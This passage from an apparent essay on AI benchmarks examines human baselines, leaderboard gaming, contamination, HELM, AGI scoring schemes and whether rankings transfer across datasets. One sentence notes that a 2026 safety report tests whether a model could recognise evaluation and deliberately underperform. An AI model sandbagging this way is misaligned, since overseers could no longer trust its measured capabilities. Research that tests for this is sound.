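| Answering yes-or-no questions | 89.0 | 90.4 | +1.4 |
| Judging a writer's commitment to a clause | 97.4 | 96.7 | −0.7 |
| Choosing a cause or effect | 100.0 | 98.4 | −1.6 |
| Answering questions that draw on several sentences | 66.9 | 76.0 | +9.1 |
| Filling in names missing from news stories | 91.5 | 94.3 | +2.8 |
| Deciding whether one text follows from another | 93.6 | 93.2 | −0.4 |
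| Telling whether a word has the same sense twice | 80.0 | 77.5 | −2.5 |
| Working out what a pronoun refers to | 100.0 | 95.9 | −4.1 |
| **Average** | **89.8** | **90.3** | **+0.5** |

People did better than DeBERTa on five of SuperGLUE's eight tasks. DeBERTa's overall lead depends on the task with questions about several sentences, and without it people would lead by 93.1 to 92.3. There is no particular reason to leave that task out, but the claim "better than people on average" depended on SuperGLUE's choice to weight the tasks equally. Other weights could also have made DeBERTa's lead larger.

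The column of human scores also needs context. *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?* (Declerck, Tedeschi and colleagues, 2023) traced how researchers had produced these scores. For four of these tasks, including the pronoun task, the score is based on the majority vote of five online workers on 100 questions. Majority voting would tend to raise human scores, since it cancels out individual mistakes. For word senses, the score is an average of individual scores. The people who filled in missing names earned about $3.60 an hour, and nobody reported the pay of the four people who answered the questions about several sentences. Declerck and colleagues suspect that low pay led to careless work on some tasks, though they did not test this.

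They also found errors in the answer key. One passage describes shower gel as a perfectly acceptable substitute for shampoo, and the question is whether it is bad to wash your hair with shower gel. The official answer is yes, so a reader who follows the passage and answers no is marked wrong.

These details affect what "human performance" refers to, but they don't mean that DeBERTa was worse than people at these tasks. By 2023, several systems had passed the human score, which ranked eighth on SuperGLUE's leaderboard, and some led by wide margins on individual tasks.

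### When the score becomes the goal

A leaderboard publicly ranks systems by their scores. This makes comparison easy and also gives researchers a reason to work on whatever raises the score. Eriksson and colleagues connect this with Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops working well once people start aiming for it.

This can happen without anyone cheating. A team tries dozens of changes to its system and keeps those that raise the score. Some changes improve the ability being tested, while others only suit the kind of question in this test, and people reading the leaderboard cannot tell which is which. Branford and Kraft cite SWE-bench, a coding benchmark for which some developers are thought to choose training examples that closely resemble the test problems.

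A system may even have seen the test questions during training. Eriksson and colleagues cite a 2023 experiment in which GPT-4 regularly solved easy programming problems posted on a contest website before 5 September 2021, but none posted later. The model had probably memorised the earlier answers. Readers need to know about such overlap to interpret a score, but only 9 of the 30 models that another team examined in 2024 came with any report of it.

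Leaderboards also influence which research people do. Raji and colleagues say that chess had this effect in the 1960s, when AI researchers concentrated on searching through long sequences of possible moves and neglected other problems. Sponsors often intend to steer research. For example, an American standards agency spent over $6.5 million between 1993 and 1998 on a face recognition challenge because the Department of Defense wanted the technology. Raji and colleagues think general benchmarks are much further from any particular use than such contests are. If a face recognition contest rewards the wrong thing, the sponsor will find out when it tries to use the winning system, but a contest in "language understanding" has no such user to discover the problem.

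Dave, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem*, describe how benchmark scores influence investors, journalists and customers as well as researchers, so that money goes to high scorers and everyone has more reason to chase scores. They simulated this market with six AI developers and 51 groups of customers. In the simulation, keeping the test questions secret reduced the gap between scores and customer satisfaction on most benchmarks but widened it on a few. The simulation assumes that benchmarks reward reasoning and coding more than customers need, so the gap itself is not a finding about real markets, and they offer their results as hypotheses to test. Still, the results give a reason to doubt that secrecy alone would solve the problem.

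Raji and colleagues concede that there is strong evidence on the other side. They write that today's deep learning "would not have been possible without ImageNet", and that GLUE first showed how successful BERT was. When the ImageNet contest was about to end, Import AI's *Issue 35* (2017) credited it with two "scientific lightning strikes", the 2012 result that brought deep learning to prominence and the residual networks that Microsoft introduced in 2015, which soon became a standard tool. On GLUE, the language models GPT and BERT scored 72.8 and 80.2, while the best system without the new training methods scored 63.7. Wang and colleagues think GLUE's mix of tasks made it well suited to showing what such models could do.

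So researchers used two benchmarks with fairly arbitrary contents to identify methods that proved valuable far beyond them. This is hard to reconcile with Branford and Kraft's remark that many prominent benchmarks only mislead the public and exclude outsiders, at least if the remark applies to benchmarks like these. It fits more easily with Raji and colleagues' argument, because a test can show that one method is better than another without measuring vision or language in general. Whether such rankings carry over to other tests is a separate question. Nobody can rerun the 2010s with a different benchmark, so we can't know whether deep learning needed ImageNet or whether the field overlooked something better.

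### From the leaderboard to the press release

Raji and colleagues think the distortion is worst in marketing, where companies present a benchmark score as a sign of how a product will perform. They give two examples but make both sound a little simpler than they are.

In May 2015 the Chinese search company Baidu boasted of beating Google and Microsoft on ImageNet, according to *Rule breach gets Baidu team sidelined in AI contest* (2015). Within weeks, the contest's organisers announced that the team had broken the rules. ImageNet (2015) allowed two submissions a week to its test server, but Baidu's team used at least 30 accounts to submit at least 200 times between 28 November 2014 and 13 May 2015, about four times the limit. More than 40 of those submissions were made in five days in March.

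The organisers explained that extra submissions let a team pick the luckiest of many similar systems and use the results to decide which methods to develop next. If 200 versions of a system all had a true error rate of 5 percent on a test of 100,000 images, chance alone would make their measured error rates vary with a standard deviation of about 0.07 percentage points. If the versions made their mistakes independently, the best of the 200 would look about 0.19 points better than it really was, compared with about 0.15 points for the best of the 48 or so submissions that the rules allowed. Similar versions make similar mistakes, so the real gain would be smaller. The extra submissions therefore gave Baidu little more benefit from luck than the permitted number would have, and the more serious problem was probably that the team could learn from the test itself.

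The organisers asked Baidu to stay out for 12 months. Its team apologised for a "mistake", and Baidu then dismissed the team's leader, Ren Wu, who disputed that there was an official limit (AIwire, 2015). Raji and colleagues write that Baidu cheated to inflate claims about its products. The organisers' account shows that the team broke the rules but not why. Inverse suggested another motive, that high scores impress the researchers technology companies want to hire.

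The other example is DeBERTa. On 6 January 2021, Microsoft (2021) announced that the model had surpassed human performance on SuperGLUE. Raji and colleagues quote Microsoft's statement that this "marks an important milestone toward general AI", but they leave out the next sentence, in which the company's researchers wrote that the model was "by no means reaching the human-level intelligence of NLU" (natural language understanding). The researchers explained that people are very good at using what they know from old tasks to do a new one with little or no demonstration.

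The quotation is therefore a little unfair, but the announcement does support the wider point. Microsoft did not mention in it that SuperGLUE tests only English. It also said that DeBERTa would go into the technology behind Bing, Office and other products, although SuperGLUE does not test how well a system performs in any of them. VentureBeat repeated Microsoft's caveat and said that SuperGLUE was neither a perfect nor a complete test of language ability. HotHardware's *Microsoft AI Surpasses Humans In Natural Language Understanding With SuperGLUE Benchmark* left the caveat out, called the result "a massive leap forward" and closed with the line about general AI. Its headline used "humans" for the votes of five online workers on 100 questions, and "natural language understanding" for eight English tasks.

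Microsoft's researchers had made a more careful claim about ImageNet some years earlier. When their system's error rate fell below the estimated human rate of 5.1 percent, Microsoft quoted them as saying that it was the first to surpass human-level performance "on this visual recognition challenge". That phrase limits the claim to what they had tested without making the result less impressive.

Developers now make similar claims about safety testing. When Google released Gemini 3 in November 2025, it called the model's safety evaluations the "most comprehensive" it had run on any of its AI models (Fortune, 2025). This claim compares the evaluations with those of Google's earlier models, so it could be true even if all of these evaluations left out the same important risk.

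In its update on responsible AI, Google (2026) describes a "comprehensive approach to stress test our systems against our policies and frameworks". The testing includes "scaled evaluations" and red teaming, in which people deliberately try to make a system misbehave. Google tests for violations of its own rules, so a harm that those rules do not mention could escape even a very thorough check. Readers also can't learn from a description of methods which harms the company tested for.

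Google's *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), an October safety report on a single model, separately assesses misuse for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons and misuse for cyberattacks. The weapons part includes outside testing and a section on whether the model could tell that it was being evaluated and deliberately underperform. A specialist can check a list like this for omissions, but nobody can do so when an evaluation is described only as "comprehensive".

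## Whether broader suites and taxonomies solve the problem

A reader can look for gaps in a test only if its makers have listed what it covers. Raji and colleagues doubt that a longer list would be enough, because it would still be incomplete, like Grover's museum after any number of new rooms. Some benchmark makers have simply gathered more tasks. Others have mapped the whole field first and marked the parts they leave untested, and still others have based their list of what to test on a psychological theory of human intelligence.

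### Adding more tasks

SuperGLUE had eight tasks. OpenAI tested GPT-3, an early large language model, on 42 datasets. MMLU (Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding) has questions in 57 subjects, and BIG-bench is another large collection. In one of MMLU's anatomy questions, the model must choose the term for the body's ability to maintain its normal state from anabolism, catabolism, tolerance and homeostasis.

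More subjects do make a suite better evidence. A system that has only learned to look for words like "superb" will do badly on anatomy, and separate results for each subject can show where a model is weak. But picking "homeostasis" from a list of four doesn't test whether a model can explain it to a worried patient, and neither do 57 subjects in the same format. The list of subjects also doesn't show which one to add next or how much is still untested.

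### HELM and its map of what is missing

In *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models*, Liang, Bommasani and colleagues (2022) built their benchmark, HELM, by first listing what is worth testing instead of starting with datasets. They accept that nobody can test a language model on everything, so they argue that an evaluator should make such a list, choose from it openly, and state what is missing.

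They listed the standard tasks in each subject area of a major 2022 conference on language processing. They removed tasks that need pictures or a second language, then kept those they thought ordinary users deal with directly: question answering, information retrieval, summarization, sentiment analysis and toxicity detection (spotting abusive text). They added a sixth category for other ways of sorting text, such as working out what a bank's customer is complaining about. Sixteen "core scenarios", each a dataset or a group of datasets, represent the six categories.

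They listed desirable qualities in a similar way, using the topics on which AI conferences invite papers. The combined list has 32 entries, from accuracy to emotional intelligence. They kept seven that they could measure without seeing inside a model: accuracy, calibration, robustness, fairness, bias, toxicity and efficiency. When a well-calibrated model gives its answers a probability of 70 percent, about 70 percent of them are right. A robust model still does well when the text contains typing errors, for example.

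Sixteen scenarios and seven qualities make a grid of 112 cells. Liang and colleagues filled 98 of them, or 87.5 percent, and most of the other 14 make no sense, because a model that only picks an answer from a list writes nothing that could be toxic. The percentage depends on the choice of grid, however. With all 32 qualities as columns there would be 512 cells, and the same 98 results would fill about 19 percent of them. (This is a rough comparison, since the team examined a few other qualities in separate tests.)

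HELM's best-known figure is also about coverage. Before HELM, the average model had results on only 17.9 percent of the core scenarios, and two major models had no dataset in common. Liang's team ran 30 models under the same conditions and raised the figure to 96.0 percent. This made models easier to compare, but the figure measures how many of the core scenarios each model was run on, not how much of language those scenarios cover.

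The grid can reveal weaknesses that accuracy alone would hide. One model from Microsoft and Nvidia had the third-highest score on questions about stories, 72.6 percent, but it fell to 38.9 percent when the team counted its worst result across small changes to the text, such as typing errors.

Some omissions are also easy to see. HELM's list of tasks includes conversation, but the team left it for a companion study. They published HELM in November 2022, before ChatGPT came out, as Liang, Mai and colleagues (2023) recalled in *HELM Lite*. Within weeks, conversation was the most talked-about use of language models, and readers could see from the list that HELM's results did not cover it. Liang and colleagues also say that HELM lacks text from medicine, finance, education and customer service, and covers no language except English.

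Liang and colleagues' list of conference topics left out some things people were already doing. By looking at companies, they noticed that start-ups were selling tools that wrote advertising copy, a task language researchers don't usually study. They concede that nobody can conceive of "the true full space of tasks" until the technology that prompts those ideas exists. So researchers can use a taxonomy to find which of its categories are empty, but not to prove that it includes every category.

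A category that a benchmark covers may also be tested more narrowly than its label suggests. HELM's only core test of sentiment analysis is a set of film reviews, and both of its summarization datasets come from the news. Liang and colleagues also knowingly chose to cover each task and each kind of text without testing every combination of the two. Six tasks and six kinds of text would make 36 combinations, but six datasets are enough to include each task and each kind of text once. They warn that this approach can miss important combinations, such as detecting toxicity in text by marginalized groups.

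Two datasets for the same skill can support opposite conclusions, so an evaluator who uses only one can be wrong about the other. OpenBookQA and HellaSwag both test common sense. On OpenBookQA, the more accurate models were also better calibrated, with a correlation above 0.8. On HellaSwag, the more accurate models were worse calibrated, with a correlation above 0.85 between accuracy and calibration error.

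Liang and colleagues decline to give each model an overall score because they think no way of combining the results would suit everyone. But they do rank models on each quality by *win rate*, the share of head-to-head comparisons a model wins against other models across the core scenarios. OpenAI's text-davinci-002 won more than 90 percent of its comparisons on accuracy. A narrow win counts as much as a win by 40 points, and adding a weak model tends to raise the other models' rates. Nine of the 16 scenarios are question answering, so that task supplies more than half of the comparisons, though nobody had argued that it makes up more than half of language use. *Efficient Benchmarking of Language Models* (2023) treated the average win rate as HELM's overall result.

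Identifying gaps in a benchmark takes much less work than filling them. The HELM team hoped it would be a "living benchmark" whose gaps people would keep filling, and some did. Stanford CRFM's *HELM Arabic* (2025), for example, added a leaderboard for one of the missing languages. But under HELM's *Maintenance Mode Policy*, volunteers have only kept the software running since June 1, 2026, and nobody will add new evaluations.

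### Ten abilities from a theory of human intelligence

Raji and colleagues had asked for tasks chosen systematically or from a theory. HELM's selection was fairly systematic. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) used a theory and applied it to artificial general intelligence (AGI), the broader goal that Raji and colleagues had set aside. It defines AGI as an AI that at least equals a well-educated adult in the range and quality of its thinking.

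Their list of abilities comes from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists built from about a century of mental testing. Researchers give many people a range of tests, and when the same people tend to do well or badly on a group of tests, they take it as a sign of an underlying ability. The theory places dozens of narrow abilities under a smaller number of broad ones, with general intelligence at the top. According to *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026), Hendrycks and colleagues started from a list of 16 broad abilities by the psychologist Kevin McGrew, one of their co-authors. They dropped six physical or sensory abilities, such as smell and touch, and used the rest to define ten for machines.

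Each of the ten is worth 10 points out of 100, and a full 100 would mean AGI. Hendrycks and colleagues gave these scores to two OpenAI models:

| Ability (10 points each) | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
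| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27** | **57** |

Stronger models have since appeared, so these numbers are useful here mainly to show how different abilities contribute to the total. For example, a third of the 30-point rise comes from handling images and sound, which the paper treats GPT-4 as unable to do.

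Hendrycks and colleagues specify tasks without tying them to fixed datasets. Anyone can assess a model by hand, using the best tests available at the time. This is a good answer to the complaint that a dataset ends up defining the ability it is supposed to measure. But it also means that two graders can reach different totals. Hendrycks and colleagues accept this, and so give up the impartial referee who made the Common Task Framework work.

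The theory does not determine how much each ability should count. Hendrycks and colleagues chose equal weights to favour breadth, and say that other weights could be reasonable. GPT-5 has full marks for two abilities and none for another, so its total could be anything from 0 to 100 depending on the weights.

Dividing the abilities differently also changes the weights. Hendrycks and colleagues count storing and retrieving long-term memories as two abilities and all knowledge as one, while McGrew's list of 16 has one entry for long-term memory and two for knowledge. Under McGrew's division, GPT-5 would get 2 points out of 10 for long-term memory, instead of 4 out of 20. If it did equally well on both kinds of knowledge, it would get 18 out of 20 for them, instead of 9 out of 10, and its total would rise by 7 points to 64.

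The weights within each ability are just as debatable. Drawing circles quickly with a mouse is worth 1 point, as much as planning. Transcribing speech is worth 4 points, twice as much as physics, chemistry and biology combined.

Adding up the points also lets strengths make up for weaknesses. Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, objects that a system with 90 percent for speed would earn 9 points towards AGI even if it could remember nothing from one session to the next. Hendrycks and colleagues agree that the total can mislead, because a system could score 90 and still have a kind of amnesia, so they recommend publishing all ten scores.

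Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, changes the arithmetic instead. For *n* scores *s*₁ to *s*ₙ, Fourati uses the generalized mean

((*s*₁ᵖ + … + *s*ₙᵖ) / *n*)^(1/*p*)

where *p* controls how far a strength can offset a weakness. With *p* = 1 this is the ordinary average. As *p* approaches 0 it becomes the geometric mean, and at −1 it is the harmonic mean. For a system with scores of 90 and 10, these three give 50, 30 and 18. Fourati averages the results for all values of *p* from −1 to 1, which gives 7 percent for GPT-4 and 24 percent for GPT-5. (Fourati's ordinary average for GPT-5 is 58, from slightly different scores.)

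The new figures depend on how Fourati handles scores of zero. A single zero makes a geometric mean zero, whatever the other nine scores are, so Fourati replaces zeros with a millionth of full marks. That gives GPT-5 a geometric mean of 16 percent, while a thousandth would give about 31 percent. Fourati also points out that GPT-5 scored between 10 and 18 percent on a difficult reasoning test, which is closer to 24 percent than to 58. This is weak support, because percentages on different tests have no fixed relation to each other.

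### Other lists from 2026

*Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) draws on the same theory but gives sensing and movement half of its generality score, so a system with full marks for language and reasoning but none for sensing and movement would get 50 percent. Hendrycks and colleagues leave out movement and touch, so a machine without a body loses no points for lacking them. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) argues more generally that the theory provides a basis for the list of abilities, but evaluators still have to choose the weights, adapt tests meant for people and decide how to combine the results.

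*Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), a framework from Google DeepMind, draws more widely on psychology and neuroscience. It also lists ten abilities, but a different set: perception, generation, attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (knowing and controlling one's own thinking), executive functions (such as planning), problem solving, and social cognition. It leaves out speed because speed depends partly on hardware. It has no separate heading for mathematics, but it does have one for social cognition, which Hendrycks and colleagues spread across several abilities.

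Burnell and colleagues, who call their list of ten abilities a starting point, propose reporting a separate result for each ability instead of a total. They would give the same tasks to a representative sample of adults with at least a secondary education, and report the percentage of them that a system outperforms on each ability. This avoids the argument over how to weight the abilities, though an evaluator must still combine the tasks within each ability. The profiles they publish are of imaginary systems, because they think existing tests leave large gaps in metacognition, attention, learning and social cognition.

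Two expert teams drew on the science of human thought and produced different lists, so the science has not narrowed the choice to one. Their choices were still far less arbitrary than the rooms in Grover's museum, and "samples of convenience" would be an unfair description of either list.

### Whether human categories fit machines

Besides listing abilities, a theory of abilities can justify a general claim from a small sample, much as a chemist can generalize from one piece of gold. People who do well on one vocabulary test tend to do well on others, so a psychologist can use a few items to represent a broad ability. But psychologists found these patterns in people, and a machine that works differently need not share them. If it doesn't, the items that represent working memory in a person may represent very little in the machine.

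*A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh, 2026) reports signs of such a mismatch. In one of its tests, the player opens boxes to find hidden tokens and loses marks for reopening boxes that cannot contain one. Eleven people scored 0.90 out of 1 from memory and 0.98 when they could see a record of their moves, so remembering was their main difficulty. The models always had the record, yet several scored close to zero on the harder version with pictures. GPT-5's score rose from 0.631 to 0.989 when the researchers added text describing what the pictures already showed.

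Haznitrama and colleagues conclude that people struggle to remember, while models struggle to use information they already have. Some of the models' improvement may instead mean that they had trouble reading the pictures. Either way, a low score on this "working memory" test would mean something different for a model than for a person. The human sample was very small, however, with only eleven people.

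The deeper disagreement is over memory. Burnell and colleagues use a single heading for it because they think the split between short-term and long-term memory may be peculiar to human brains. Hendrycks and colleagues use three headings, together worth 30 points, of which GPT-5 gets 8. A model can partly make up for poor long-term memory by taking in a huge amount of text at once or by looking things up. Hendrycks and colleagues call this a "capability contortion" that hides a weakness and will fail on work that lasts for weeks. Burnell and colleagues would test the whole system with its built-in tools, although they agree that a model doesn't show it remembers a historical date by searching the web for it.

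Each approach suits a different question. There is good reason to ask how a system stores information when judging whether it could run a project for six months, but this doesn't matter to someone who just wants last week's grocery list back.

The mismatch matters less for the definition of AGI. Hendrycks and colleagues ask whether a machine can do what an educated adult can do, and a list of human abilities is sensible for that purpose, regardless of how the machine's own abilities relate to one another. The mismatch becomes a problem when people treat the score as evidence about untested tasks. A list of human abilities can also make a machine look less capable than it is, because it omits abilities that people lack. Burnell and colleagues give the example of sensing distances with laser light.

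### What a near-perfect score establishes

Improving systems pose another problem for all these suites and lists. A benchmark is *saturated* when the best systems score so close to the maximum that their scores no longer distinguish them. SuperGLUE replaced GLUE after little more than a year, and DeBERTa passed the human score on SuperGLUE less than two years later.

Extreme difficulty does not prevent a benchmark from saturating. FrontierMath is a collection of hard mathematics problems from the research group Epoch AI. The best score on its hardest level, Tier 4, was about 5 percent when the level appeared in July 2025 and close to the maximum by September 2026.

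If a system has not seen the answers before, a score of 97 percent shows that it can solve nearly all of a set of problems that people picked for being exceptionally hard, but not how well it would do on harder ones. Two systems with that score might be equally good on harder problems, or one might be far better.

Even a perfect score leaves some doubt about reliability. A system that fails on 3 percent of a large collection of problems has about a 5 percent chance of solving all 100 problems in a random sample (0.97^100 ≈ 0.048). A perfect score on 100 problems is therefore compatible with a failure rate of nearly 3 percent, which would mean tens of thousands of failures in a million uses.

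Difficulty is also separate from breadth. Tier 4 covers mathematics, so a near-perfect score on it is no evidence about whether the system can comfort a grieving person. Low initial scores also need careful interpretation, because makers of hard tests, like SuperGLUE's, look for tasks that current systems cannot do. The 5 percent score in July 2025 partly reflected that selection and did not mean that AI had mastered 5 percent of mathematics.

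If a model got full marks on every part of a broad suite, nobody would need to argue about how to combine the scores, because any set of weights would give 100 percent, and so would Fourati's averages. People could still disagree about whether the list of parts was complete and whether a few items were enough to represent each part.

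## What benchmark scores can show without covering everything

No benchmark suite can cover every use of language or every kind of picture, because nobody can list them all. Defenders of benchmarks can accept this and still argue that an incomplete test is informative. One argument is that different benchmarks tend to rank systems in the same order, so a ranking on one dataset is a good guide to rankings on others. Another is that scores on many benchmarks rise and fall together, which suggests a general ability that a few tests might be enough to measure.

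### Three inferences from a score

People can draw a modest conclusion from a score or a very ambitious one. Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025), in *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, separate three inferences, each harder to support than the one before:

- *Generalization* is the inference to new items of the same kind. It holds if the system has not already seen the test items, and if there are enough of them, drawn independently from one source.
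- *Extrapolation* is the inference to other datasets. It needs evidence that the result stays much the same when the data, the exact task or the metric changes.
- *Conceptualization* is the inference to the ability in general. It needs an argument that the task captures the ability, that the data represent its parts, and that the metric rewards what people would call doing it well.

Suppose a system correctly labels 90 percent of a thousand sentences from film reviews. Generalization is the inference that it will do about as well on other sentences from film reviews, which the statistics used in polling can support. Extrapolation is the inference that it will also do well on hotel reviews or complaints to a bank, which somebody can check by testing the system on them. Conceptualization is the inference that the system can tell how people feel, and no further dataset can settle that by itself.

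The metric alone can make a benchmark score misleading. In the ImageNet contest, a system could offer five labels for each picture and was counted as right if the official label was among them. Freiesleben and Zezulka point out that a system that answers "miniature schnauzer, tiger, pirate, shovel, fan" for a picture of a miniature schnauzer gets full marks, while one that offers two other kinds of schnauzer gets nothing, even if its remaining guesses correctly name other things in the picture.

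Each of these inferences can be about a score, such as 90 percent, or a rank, such as first out of nine. The distinction matters for ImageNet because scores and ranks behave very differently on new data.

### New pictures, nearly the same order

Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, made a new test set of 10,000 pictures by repeating the original procedure as closely as they could. They took pictures from the same photo-sharing site, Flickr, uploaded at around the same time, and gave Mechanical Turk workers the original labelling instructions. Then they ran more than 60 existing systems on the new pictures. These are some of the results:

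| System | Old accuracy | New accuracy | Old rank | New rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PNASNet | 82.9% | 72.2% | 1 | 3 |
| NASNet | 82.5% | 72.2% | 4 | 1 |
| ResNet-152 | 78.3% | 67.0% | 21 | 21 |
| Inception v3 | 78.0% | 66.1% | 23 | 24 |
| VGG-19 | 74.2% | 61.9% | 43 | 44 |
| AlexNet | 56.5% | 44.0% | 64 | 64 |

Accuracy fell by 11 to 14 points, but the models' ranking hardly changed. The changes at the top mean little, since the gap between NASNet and PNASNet is smaller than the new accuracies' margin of error of about one point.

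A margin of one point also rules out chance as the reason for the fall. Another suspect was overuse of the old test. Researchers had been adjusting their systems to it for years, and the limit on submissions that Baidu's team broke was meant to prevent this kind of thing. But if overuse were the cause, the later systems should have gained less on the new pictures than on the old ones. They gained slightly more. The results lie close to the line

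new accuracy = 1.11 × old accuracy − 20.2

so each point gained on the old test was worth about 1.11 points on the new one. Recht and colleagues think the new pictures were simply a little harder, and they could recover almost the original accuracies by using only the easiest pictures they had collected.

This result supports ImageNet's rankings more than its percentages. When systems could give five answers per picture, the best system's error rate rose from about 4 percent on the original pictures to about 10 percent on the new ones, an increase roughly equal to five years of progress. This complicates Microsoft's comparison with a human error rate of 5.1 percent. People might also make more mistakes on the new pictures, so the result does not show that the systems were worse than people. But a slightly different set of pictures would have changed both Microsoft's error rate and the human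 one.

### ImageNot

While Recht and colleagues kept as close to ImageNet as possible, Salaudeen and Hardt (2024), in *ImageNot*, went as far from it as they could while keeping its size. Their dataset has 1,000 categories with 1,000 pictures each, like the ImageNet contest, but the categories are nouns that ImageNet lacks, such as "cleats". They chose the categories without considering whether they formed a sensible set. A program matched pictures from the web to categories by comparing their captions with dictionary definitions, and no human checked the labels, so many are wrong.

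Salaudeen and Hardt then took nine network designs, from AlexNet in 2012 to some that appeared after the contest ended, and trained each from scratch on ImageNot. They were asking whether a method that produces better systems from one dataset also does so from another, whereas Recht asked whether a finished system still works on new pictures.

The nine designs came out in the same order as on ImageNet. If the order were random, the chance of this would be 1 in 362,880. Accuracy was much lower, about 40 percent for AlexNet and 60 percent for the best design, compared with 57 and 85 percent on ImageNet. But the best design was about one and a half times as accurate as AlexNet on both datasets, and the other designs' gains over AlexNet matched almost as well, with a correlation of 0.99.

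Anyone who knows the expected order of the designs can be tempted to keep adjusting the training until that order appears, so Salaudeen and Hardt decided in advance to give every design the same fixed amount of tuning.

This is about as close as anyone can get to rerunning the 2010s with a different benchmark. It suggests that the field would have recognised the same designs as improvements if it had competed on ImageNot. It cannot show which designs people would have invented then, or whether they abandoned something better because of ImageNet, since all nine come from the field's actual history. Salaudeen and Hardt also chose influential, widely available designs. A design that worked only on ImageNet would probably not have become popular, so this choice may make the agreement look slightly better than it would for a random selection of ImageNet entries.

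Even so, the result complicates one of Raji and colleagues' objections, that ImageNet's categories are arbitrary, because methods rank in the same order on a dataset with deliberately arbitrary categories and unreliable labels as they do on ImageNet. Hardt draws the general lesson in the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems' *The emerging science of machine learning benchmarks*, where he calls rankings, rather than scores, the "primary scientific export" of benchmarks. He thinks most of the familiar complaints about benchmarks are true, but he is interested in why benchmarks worked anyway.

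### Where the order stops holding

ImageNot differs from ImageNet in many ways, but its pictures also come from the web, as do those in most of the datasets researchers have used to check whether ImageNet's rankings transfer. Kornblith et al., in *Do Better ImageNet Models Transfer Better?*, found that a system's accuracy on ImageNet had a correlation of 0.96 with its accuracy on other datasets after further training on them. Fang, Kornblith and Schmidt (2023), in *Does progress on ImageNet transfer to real-world datasets?*, later found that all 12 datasets in that study came from the web.

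Fang and colleagues therefore turned to six image datasets collected for practical tasks. They took 19 models already trained on ImageNet, trained them further on each dataset and tuned them carefully. The table shows the average gain on each dataset for every 10 points of extra ImageNet accuracy, among models that scored above 70 percent on ImageNet.

| Job | Gain per 10 points on ImageNet |
|---|---|
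| Locating proteins in cells | 2.9 |
| Identifying animals in camera-trap pictures | 1.1 |
| Detecting melanoma | 0.5 |
| Identifying diseases of cassava leaves | 0.2 |
| Grading diabetic eye disease | 0.1 |
| Classifying satellite pictures | 0.0 |

On four of the six tasks, years of progress on ImageNet brought almost no improvement. The eye disease task still had room for improvement, so a performance ceiling doesn't explain the result there. Varying the colours and angles of the training pictures more raised the score by about 0.03, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement with the doctors. With this and other improvements in place, an older 50-layer network scored 0.896, while its 152-layer version, which does better on ImageNet, scored 0.890. The winner of a public contest on the same data reached 0.936.

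When Fang and colleagues included the weaker, mostly older systems, the link with ImageNet looked strong again. The big early gains carried over to these jobs, but the smaller later ones often didn't. *Are we done with ImageNet?* (2020) found a similar pattern when it rescored systems with more careful labels. Among the weaker half of the systems, each extra point on the old labels went with 0.86 points on the new ones. The relationship was weaker among the best systems, and several agreed with the new labels better than ImageNet's official labels did. When a system is already more accurate than the official labels, a higher ImageNet score may just mean that it has learned their mistakes.

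Rankings of language models are even less stable. The reversal on Hinduism that Diddee and colleagues found is an extreme case, but disagreement is common. In *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026) ranked 61 models on 24 benchmarks and measured how well each pair of rankings agreed using Kendall's tau, the share of model pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. The average was 0.52. Ignoring ties, this means that two benchmarks put a pair of models in the same order about 76 percent of the time on average, compared with 50 percent by chance. Benchmarks in the same subject did not reliably agree more. For example, tau was 0.55 for the two mathematics benchmarks.

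Zhang and colleagues suspected that some models had more practice than others at certain kinds of test. Everyone who trained a system on ImageNet used the same pictures, but each company trains its language models on its own collection of text, which may contain a lot of material like one benchmark and little like another. So the researchers gave every model the same extra training for each benchmark before testing it, training 1,464 versions in all. Average agreement between benchmarks rose to 0.76, which means they ranked about 88 percent of model pairs in the same order. Agreement improved for 274 of the 276 pairs of benchmarks, and for the two mathematics benchmarks it rose to 0.84. *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* (2026) reports a similar improvement for the same two benchmarks, using a method that needs no training examples and did not change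 rankings that already agreed.

This supports the claim that rankings transfer, but the rankings now compare models after equal preparation. Hardt likens the choice to one between a weaker student who has crammed for the exam and a stronger one who hasn't. A company that plans to train a model further for its own purposes should want the stronger student, so it should use the ranking after equal preparation. Someone who asks a chatbot a question gets the model as it is, with whatever cramming it has done. Zhang and colleagues say that ordinary testing is still useful for judging a model that is ready for use. They tested only fairly small models, with no more than 14 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), so the largest commercial systems might behave differently.

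Many language benchmarks also combine several tasks into one ranking, and Hardt warns that these rankings lack the stability of those from the ImageNet era. Adding a few weak models to a popular suite can change the order of the top models, for much the same reason that HELM's win rates depend on which models are compared.

### Choosing a method and predicting its performance

With a reliable ranking, people can pick the better of two systems without knowing how good either one is. Suppose two systems for spotting diseased leaves make 5 and 8 mistakes in every 100 pictures on a benchmark. On a real farm, they might make 10 and 16 mistakes, or 40 and 46. The order is the same in both cases, which is enough for a researcher choosing which design to develop further. A farmer who can accept 15 mistakes in 100 also needs to know the error rates on the farm, because the better system is good enough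 in the first case but not in the second.

The best design's error rate rose from roughly 15 percent on ImageNet to roughly 40 percent on ImageNot, and no one could have predicted this from the ranking. Part of the rise comes from wrong labels in ImageNot, which cause some correct answers to be scored as mistakes, but a user could not tell how much from the two scores alone.

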